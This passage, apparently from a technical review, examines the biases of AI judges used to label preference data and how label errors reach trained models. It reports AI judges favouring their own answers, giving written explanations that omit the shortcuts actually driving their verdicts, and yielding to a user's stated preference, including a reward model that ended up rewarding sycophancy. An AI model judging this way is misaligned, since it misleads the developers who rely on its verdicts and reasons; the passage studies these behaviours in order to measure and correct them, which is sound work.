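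AI judges also pick winners when people are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a widely used judge prompt produced a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should help or refuse, the judge favoured helping in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. A model would therefore score badly if it refused whenever a substantial minority of people wanted it to.

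An AI judge that ignores minority views can look skilled when it is compared with a majority label. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of preferring answer A. Two people then agree 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks A matches the majority of a three-person panel 78% of the time. The judge seems more reliable than people, although it never reflects the view of the other 30%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing both the judge and a person left out of the panel with pooled ratings from the others. On three software engineering tasks, the best judges from earlier research scored below people overall. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The result may not hold for every task. In 84.1% of comparisons in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge of persuasive arguments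 agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the person left out did.

How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on what they are asked to rate. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five AI judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. When they rated how well the answers did the task, agreement between AI and people was 88% of the level among people. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66%.

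AI judges' answers still reflect some human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that different models disagree with one another much more on texts that people also disagree about. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models a "hard to say" option, and they chose it more often when annotators were split. A developer who runs several judges, or lets them answer "hard to say", can therefore detect some contested cases that a single forced choice would hide.

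Predicting how people will split is harder. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict the share of annotators who would give a particular label. On items that strongly divided people, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than comparable chat models, beating them in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a sample of cases the researchers examined, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek models from early 2025 and related models, so newer ones may do better.

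An AI judge's default verdicts also resemble some people's more than others'. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was with those of annotators in American-style demographic groups. The models came closest to White and college-educated annotators, and were about equally close to men and women. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which covers legal judgements of what is reasonable, reports that models rarely lean strongly towards one group on a single question, but that small leanings in the same direction can add up over many questions.

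Telling the judge to answer as a member of a group can move its ratings further from that group's. Black annotators rated comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt to answer as a Black annotator raised the ratings of models trained to follow instructions by 0.080, leaving them further from Black annotators' actual ratings than they were without the prompt. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, but a prompt to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

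### Keeping the disagreement

Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label is an easy first step for developers who already have several labels per pair. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained this way did not learn which pairs were contested. They therefore trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer. The mean estimates how good people find the answer overall, and the variance estimates how much their opinions differ. The researchers then measured how often each model ranked a strongly contested pair as more divisive than one that annotators agreed on, where guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on all labels scored 0.438 and the new one scored 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting individual preferences.

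A score of 0.615 is still modest. Developers could use such a model to find contested pairs and remove them or treat them separately, but not to learn which users want which answer. Training it also requires several labels per pair, which multiplies the cost of human labelling.

Separate reward models for groups or individuals can serve people who want short answers and people who want long ones. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that such models fitted each group of workers better, but leaves their extra computing requirements for later study. Each model also learns from fewer labels. In the 60/40 example, the model for people who want long answers would have only 40% of the data. The developer must then find out which group a user belongs to, by asking or by inferring it from earlier conversations, as some researchers do with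 logs of real chats.

Both methods need data that shows who gave each label. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, with information about their backgrounds. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. To give annotators a real choice, the researchers told one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, instead of sampling each answer independently. On the prompts from their survey, this raised the share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%.

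Demographic categories are only a rough guide to what a person wants. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's past labels or stated values predicted their judgements better than their demographics did. A dataset that follows each annotator across many comparisons is therefore more useful for personal reward models than one that records only age, sex and nationality. However, it costs more to collect and reveals more about the people in it.

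## Systematic biases of AI judges

When an AI judge picks the longer of two answers, that answer may be better. To find out whether length itself affected the choice, researchers change the length, keep the substance the same, and see whether the judge still prefers that answer. They test the order of the answers, their formatting and their tone in the same way.

### The reversal test

Suppose a judge compares two replies to the customer with the late parcel. It prefers reply C, which asks for the order number, to reply D, which apologises at length. A researcher then adds the words "as leading experts recommend" to D and repeats the comparison. If the judge now picks D, its verdict has reversed, although D is no more useful than before. The reversal rate is the share of verdicts that reverse across many pairs.

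*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini repeatedly compared the same answers using the same prompt, its verdicts flipped at rates ranging from 0% on some questions to 46% on one coding question. Before attributing a changed verdict to an edit, researchers therefore need to know how often the judge's verdicts change without one. They also need to check that the edit has not changed the answer's quality, since a list may be easier to follow than the paragraph it replaced. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this second problem by using questions with known answers. It adds invented citations, a confident tone or professional formatting to incorrect answers, so a judge that prefers them is wrong regardless of their presentation.

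Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. They started from pairs of answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, where people had chosen the better answer. For seven features of style, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing or weakening it in the better one. For the other biases, the researchers moved the better answer from first place to second, inserted a misleading remark into the prompt, or put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. A stronger model then removed rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, leaving 4,504 pairs.

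The reversal rate in JudgeBiasBench is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. These are the rates, in percent, for eight of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Claimed authority | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
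| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus-7B | 30.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | – | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 11.4 |

Prometheus-7B did worst overall, although its developers trained it specifically for judging. The last row shows a reward model, which scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

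These rates overstate the bias of the best judges. After the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 384 verdicts wrong that it had previously got right, but it also corrected 291 earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Many of its reversals may come from unstable verdicts or from a bias against some of the added features. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1,087 previously correct verdicts wrong and corrected only 118 mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, which is worse than random guessing.

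A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its resistance to bias. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right on about 83% of the unaltered pairs, but one had a reversal rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. Reward models also reacted strongly to statements of identity. Adding a remark about the writer's race before the better answer reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as discrimination, but it could partly be a penalty for irrelevance, since a personal remark has no place in most answers. Comparing the effects of different identities would help to separate the two explanations.

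### Order

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates the effect of answer order from random variation. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the two answers changed 47 verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, 19 by Qwen3-4B, 30 by Qwen3-8B and 43 by Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B changed fewer verdicts than Qwen3-8B, so a larger judge is not always less sensitive to order.

AI judges are more sensitive to answer order when they compare more answers at once. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4o kept its verdict after the answers were swapped in 77.6% of paired comparisons, and Claude 3.5 did so in 83.2%. With three or four answers in the prompt, both figures fell below 50%.

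Developers usually correct for position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. They can then average the two verdicts or keep only the pairs where the same answer won both times. With Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only those pairs would discard 43 of every 100. The discarded pairs are probably the ones whose answers are hardest for the judge to tell apart, so the remaining labels would overrepresent easy comparisons. Averaging keeps every pair, but a judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties.

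Developers may not need to run every comparison twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on the judges' internal activations to predict which verdicts a swap would change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the number of second runs developers could skip would depend on the judge.

### Length, formatting and tone

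Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for long or neatly formatted ones, because each answer keeps its length and formatting in either position. In JudgeBiasBench, length and formatting caused more reversals than claimed authority did for almost every judge.

Zhou and colleagues chose their twelve biases in advance. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by Hamin Koo, Chanjoo Jung and two colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft, instead starts from comparisons in which people and AI judges picked different winners, and looks for features that explain the difference. This avoids treating a feature as a bias when people like it just as much. The researchers then edit answers from comparisons where the judge and people agreed, and measure how much each feature changes the verdict.

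EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), a news report on the work, reports 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The average was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a list can make a procedure easier to follow.

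*Auditing the Judge* also proposes a way to correct for bias without changing the judge. A regression estimates how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning, and the developer subtracts that amount from the verdict. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts that bias had caused.

Training the judge reduces bias further. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra answers that contained subtle errors but had a feature judges tend to favour, such as length or a confident tone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the better answer in each case. Its reversal rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the extra answers. Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, from 71.8% to 72.1%.

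But on the altered pairs, the trained judge was right 77.4% of the time, more often than on the unaltered ones. A judge that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The judge probably learned to treat these features as signs of a bad answer, because all the extra answers were bad. Such a judge might mark down a correct answer for citing a real source. The two reward models that Zhou and colleagues trained show the same pattern. Testing the judge on good answers that are long or well sourced would show whether the training had replaced one bias with its opposite.

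### Biases nobody has listed

Researchers can test only for biases they have thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and works in rounds:

1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares the answers and gives its reasons.
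3. When the judge picks the wrong answer, the system asks it to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher rewrites a second set of answers to display each candidate bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

The second set came from JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs each contain an objectively correct answer. The number of biases the system found after up to four rounds ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They included preferences for answers that presented new or unusual information and for answers that repeated the source text exactly. The biases raised the error rates of seven open models by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

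Some entries in the long lists could be due to chance, because the system accepts any rise in errors, however small. Length may also matter more than Lai and colleagues conclude. In a check on a different dataset, rewriting the worse answers raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. Most of the increase had disappeared, but they conclude from the remainder that length was not the main cause. Cutting the answers may also have removed the biased passages, so the check cannot show how much of the effect came from length.

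Lai and colleagues then used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They wrote 6,200 altered pairs and kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B picked the wrong answer in both orders, so asking in both orders would not have caught these mistakes. After people removed faulty items, 1,178 pairs remained.

The researchers then tested five stronger models, and four did no better than guessing. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. The results show that the errors carry over between models from different companies, even though the ten biases came from a small Qwen model. However, these rates don't measure errors in ordinary labelling, because the researchers had selected pairs that another judge had got wrong.

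Knowing a judge's biases can also help improve training data. Lai and colleagues used DPO to train two models on UltraFeedback's AI labels, then tested them as judges on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 21.5% before this training. It rose to 23.2% after training on the original data, but fell to 20.3% after training on a version whose worse answers displayed the discovered biases. Mistral-7B's error rate was 14.3% before training, 20.6% after training on the original data and 13.3% after training on the altered data. The altered data therefore avoided the increase in errors, though it improved each model by only about one percentage point.

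### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge can reach the same wrong verdict through ignorance as through bias. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one answer says that the square root of 36 is 6 and another says that it is 7, with a similar explanation. A judge that picks 7 may have failed to work out the square root, rather than favoured some feature of that answer. Krumdick and colleagues argue in *No Free Labels* (2025) that a judge that cannot solve a question grades answers to it badly.

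Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, report figures that fit this argument. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and asked it to choose between a right answer and a wrong one from another model. On average, the 11 judges gave the wrong answer a probability of about 37% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and about 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

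A judge's low accuracy can also hide its bias. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, added biases raised errors most in mathematics, where the judges had done best. On programming questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong 54.5% of the time before the changes and 54.1% after, because its verdicts were already close to random. A low reversal rate therefore suggests low bias only if the judge can also tell good answers from bad ones.

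Debiasing an AI judge does not give it knowledge it lacks. Li and colleagues found that a reference answer can provide that knowledge in mathematics, but correct reference answers are hardest to produce for the questions on which developers most need help.

### Self-preference

A judge's preference for its own answers could drive the feedback loop that Shi and colleagues fear. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research in which judges favoured their own model family even under objective criteria, passing wrong answers at rates of up to 50%. Judges may also favour models trained on their outputs, a bias researchers call preference leakage.

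How often a judge picks its own answers is weak evidence of self-preference, because its answers may be better. If a strong model beats a weak one on 90 of 100 questions, a fair judge would choose the strong model's answer 90 times. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right, where any vote for its own answer is a mistake. Earlier studies treated these mistakes as self-preference, but the judge may make them because it does not understand the question.

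Roytburg and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{own wrong answer beats right answer}) - P(\text{other wrong answer beats right answer})$$

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54.1%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. This gap of 20 percentage points is evidence of self-preference. Llama-3.1-70B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 28.3% and other models' about 30%.

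| Test | Average probability given to own wrong answer | Average excess | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 32.7% | 4.4 points | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 of 11 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, across all their experiments, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier work remains after this correction. On MMLU, the excess grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. They suggest that judges may favour a persuasive style that they learned in training and use in their own answers.

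Small samples may explain part of the difference between MATH500 and MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the mathematics questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B only 29. The smaller model's excess of 9.4 points on those 29 questions just missed the usual threshold for significance. The judge's own wrong answer may also differ in quality from the other model's. To check this, the researchers used only cases in which both models reached the same wrong answer, and found similar but less certain results.

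The correction changes the explanation for the errors but does not make the labels right. If a judge rates a wrong answer higher because it cannot solve the problem, the policy still trains on a wrong label. The explanation does affect the remedy, because a judge from another model family may help with self-preference, but a judge that cannot do the mathematics needs a reference answer.

Open questions have no answer key to show whose answer is better, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation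 orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear leaning. Developers therefore cannot correct every judge in the same direction.

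The weak point is how the researchers measured equality between answers. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Some "equal" answers were therefore probably better than others, and a model could look biased for choosing its own answer when that answer was better. In a check on deliberately close cases, the classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched that of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

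The baseline also cannot fully remove the effect of general style preferences. If a judge favours long answers and also writes them, it will pick its own more often, while its choices between other models' answers will not show the same advantage. For a developer, this still counts as self-preference, because the judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, but it is not evidence that the judge recognises its own writing.

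Seven of the 20 models also failed a basic test of judgement, picking the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 51% and DeepSeek-R1 55%. Both are capable reasoning models, so the prompt, which required a one-letter verdict, may have suited them badly. The self-preference scores of the seven models that failed mean little. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than eight points and four favoured others by at least as much.

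Roytburg and colleagues therefore test whether a judge is more lenient towards its own mistakes than towards another model's, while Yang and colleagues test which answer it picks when the answers seem similar in quality. Self-preference can have more effect in the second case, because the judge has no clear reason to choose either answer. The studies partly agree where they overlap. Both used questions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and both found that Google's Gemma models favoured their own answers. Gemma-2-9B had an excess of 22.9 points in the first study, and two Gemma 3 models had leanings of 15 and 18 points in the second.

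Asking the judge to explain itself first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found a decrease in some models but an increase in Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases. Yang and colleagues had more success when the judge chose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, and by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat. A shared style can still influence all five choices, which may be why much of the bias remained.

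### Panels and auditors

A panel of judges from different model families dilutes any one model's self-preference, because each judge has only one vote. How much it reduces other errors depends on whether the judges make them on the same pairs. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. But if all three are wrong on the same 15% of pairs, the vote is wrong on at least 15%, and adding more judges that make the same errors will not bring the rate below that.

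JudgeBench-Pro contains many pairs that its researchers selected for fooling one Qwen model. Four of the five other models did no better than guessing on these pairs, so a vote among those four could be unanimous and wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 models judged feedback on faulty Python programs. A correction based on some human labels cut the largest error to 1.2%, half the best panel's largest error.

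A developer can have a second model review the first one's reasoning instead of counting votes. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B answer factual questions after reading a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts or most people preferred a particular option. An auditor model, which was not warned about bias, then read the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final verdict.

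Qwen alone was right 66.5% of the time when the cue claimed expert support, and accuracy rose to 82.8% with GPT-4o as auditor. When Qwen2.5-72B itself audited a smaller Qwen model, the pair reached 74.0%, which suggests that an auditor from another family helps more. However, models from different companies may still share weaknesses. In a small comparison of responses to five prompts, the Qwen and GPT models were about as similar as models within one family.

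The most robust judge was not always the best auditor. When claims about majority opinion were present, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time judging alone, but only 40.0% of the time when it audited Qwen's answers to the same kind of question. GPT-4o corrected several biases well, but not sycophancy. When the user stated a preferred answer, Qwen was right 65.5% of the time alone, 64.0% with GPT-4o as auditor and 89.0% with GLM-5 as auditor.

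Choosing the auditor to suit the bias gave 88.4% accuracy overall, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone and 82.4% for the best single auditor. This method requires the developer to know which bias is present, and ordinary answers are not labelled with their biases. Without that knowledge, the gain over Qwen alone was about two points and required running a second model.

The benefit was larger on preference pairs. When the user had stated a preference for one answer, Qwen matched the human label only 25.5% of the time. GPT-4o's audit raised this to 53.0%, which is still close to chance.

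An auditor that relies on the first judge's reasons may also miss the real cause of a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) found that judges followed misleading shortcuts in their prompts without acknowledging them. A written explanation that mentions only accuracy and clarity is therefore weak evidence that nothing else affected the choice. Reversal tests do not depend on the explanation, so developers can use them to check an auditor or a panel as well as a single judge.

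Such tests can also save money. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine debiasing methods on five judges from four companies and found that a mid-priced model with the right method can outperform the leading models at a fraction of the cost.

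## How label errors reach the trained model and how human labels can correct them

Two judges that each mislabel 20% of pairs can affect training very differently. Random mistakes make the policy learn people's preferences more slowly and less firmly, while mistakes that all favour long answers teach it to write long answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a share e of labels flips at random, whatever the answers contain, and a share p of people truly prefer answer A. The labels for A then consist of preferences for A that did not flip, (1 − e)p, and preferences for B that did, e(1 − p). Together they make up

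$$p_{\text{observed}} = e + (1 - 2e)p$$

When e is 0.2, a true preference of 70% appears as 62%, and an even split stays even. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the answer that most people prefer still wins most of its comparisons. The ranking of many answers also stays the same, because a Borda count is an average of these preference shares and every count moves towards 50% in the same proportion.

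A flip rate of e = 0.2 leaves every difference from 50% at 0.6 times its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). A developer who knows the flip rate can also reverse the formula to estimate the true difference, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this kind of correction into DPO.

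Collecting more labels does not correct a systematic error. Suppose people prefer reply D (the long apology for the late parcel) to reply C (which asks for the order number) 38% of the time, which is a reward gap of −0.5 in the Bradley-Terry formula. An AI judge scores the replies as people do, but adds 0.8 to D for its length. The gap becomes 0.3, and the judge picks D 57% of the time. C then has about a 5% chance of winning the majority of 100 such labels, and about a one-in-a-million chance with 1,000.

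*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction between random and systematic errors for human annotators, whose state while labelling can shift their choices in a consistent direction. If the shifted labels tend to favour certain wording, the reward model may learn to reward that wording wherever it appears, whereas random errors have no common feature for it to learn.

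### How training magnifies a bias

The same work gives an example in which bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that adds only 0.12 to the reward gap. Training can turn it into a much larger change in behaviour. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for moving away from its starting point:

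$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A bonus of b for an answer multiplies the odds that the policy writes it by exp(b/β). If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a policy that would otherwise write two answers equally often writes the favoured one 77% of the time.

The same formula shows what each kind of error does to replies C and D, if the policy starts out equally likely to write either:

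| Labels | Share that favour D | Reward gap | How often the policy writes D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 38% | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| 20% flipped at random | 43% | −0.3 | 4.9% |
| Length bonus of 0.8 | 57% | 0.3 | 95% |

The random flips make the policy slightly less decisive, while the bonus makes it write the worse reply almost every time. These figures assume that training reaches the best possible policy, but in practice it often stops earlier. A larger β weakens the effect.

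### Measured effects on trained models

Reward models can tolerate many random errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their performance did not change until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. Policies seem more sensitive. In one setting in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a policy trained with DPO on the original labels beat its starting model in 85.4% of comparisons. This fell to 80.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, scored 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6% at the same noise levels. One likely reason policies seem more sensitive than reward models is that tests of reward models usually check only which answer scores higher. Random flips tend to preserve that order, but they shrink the reward gaps that determine how far a policy moves.

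Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic label errors. They flipped some of the labels in a public set of human preferences, then used the set to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with DPO. When trained on the original labels, the policy's implied rewards ranked the preferred answer higher in 63.3% of new pairs, compared with 57.0% after they flipped 40% of the labels at random. Flipping only 10% in favour of shorter answers lowered accuracy to 51.7%, close to guessing.

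Protection against random noise did not extend to length-dependent flips. Once the rate of these flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues' method nudges the policy in an unfavourable direction and gives less weight to the pairs whose reward gap then shrinks most. It did best in both tests, but it separates correct labels from wrong ones only roughly. In a test with 20% random flips, wrong labels made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth.

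Sprejer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their trained combination of judges. The combination explained more than half of the variation in preference scores when 30% of its training ratings contained random errors, but less than 40% of the variation when 50% of the ratings were systematically distorted. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the shares of bad ratings differ.

In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the errors themselves. *From Constitutions to Control* describes an error that nobody introduced deliberately. The researchers had Google's Gemma choose between answers using Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model to its choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour in their rubric. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so sycophantic answers earned a higher reward.

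They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights and desirable ones could not have negative weights. This constraint rules out a reward for sycophancy as the rubric measures it, but it works only if the developer has included the behaviour in the rubric and knows which sign its weight should have. The sign is easy to choose for sycophancy but not for length, since a longer answer may be better or worse.

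### Feedback loops

Developers often train in rounds. The improved policy writes new answers, an AI judge labels them, and training continues from that policy. If each round's penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the original one, bonuses add up across rounds.

With the same bonus of 0.12 but β at 1, one round moves the policy only from 50% to 53%. Each round's change is too small to look alarming, but after ten rounds with the same judge, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(1.2) and the policy produces the favoured answer 77% of the time.

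This drift becomes a feedback loop if the judge changes along with the policy. That can happen when one model both writes and judges the answers, or when developers train the next judge on the policy's output. As the favoured style becomes more common, the judge may give it a larger bonus. If the bonus grew by 10% per round, the policy would write the favoured answer 87% of the time after ten rounds.

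Such a loop requires a judge that favours the policy's style. Yang and colleagues found that some judges favour other models' answers instead, which would slow the drift. Developers can also stop the bonuses from accumulating by keeping the original policy as the reference in every round, as long as the judge doesn't change.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how a judge's preferences pass from one model to the next. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because that model's training data came from a generator related to the judge. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

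GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the "student", on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students against one another. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average of these two figures is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges.

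With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model showed the same pattern, so leakage is not inevitable even when a judge assesses its own student. The researchers then used GPT-4o and Gemini to vary the relationship and the training method:

| What linked the judge to the student | Leakage score |
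|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge supplied preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

The second row is the most relevant to feedback loops because the judge's preferences had passed through two generations of models with almost no loss. The last row suggests that AI labels transmit these preferences much less strongly than AI-written answers do, at least in a single round of training. A student model picks up every habit of style in an answer it imitates, whereas a label only gives it information about which way to change its own answers.

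The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, identifying them only about as accurately as guessing would. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A developer who trains a model on another model's output and then uses that other model to evaluate the result will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement. Li, Sun and colleagues tested remedies for this bias on human-labelled comparisons and found that changing the prompt did not help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, cutting their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

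### Subtracting the judge's average error

When a judge favours long answers, the developer has to remove only the part of that preference that people do not share, and needs human labels to measure that part. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the length effect made a judge worse at finding the best machine-written summaries in SummEval, where human scores also rose with length. Removing it helped only on a dataset whose human labellers did not favour length.

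A method called prediction-powered inference does this with a small sample. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge picks A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. Both people and the judge then label a random sample of 400 similar pairs, and the judge picks A in 61% of them and people in 52%. The judge's average error is 9 points in A's favour, so the corrected figure is

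$$62\% - (61\% - 52\%) = 53\%$$

The correction assumes only that the judge errs in the same way on both sets, which random sampling ensures. The developer does not need to know whether the error comes from length, tone or an unidentified bias.

The corrected figure is hardly more precise than the human labels alone. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of sampling, would be 2.5 points with just the 400 human labels. Suppose the judge and people agree on 80% of the sample. They differ on 80 pairs, with the judge alone picking A in 58 and people alone picking A in 22. The standard error is then

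$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.09^2}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Almost all of it comes from the second term, the uncertainty about the judge's error. A million AI labels would still leave the result at about 2.2 points.

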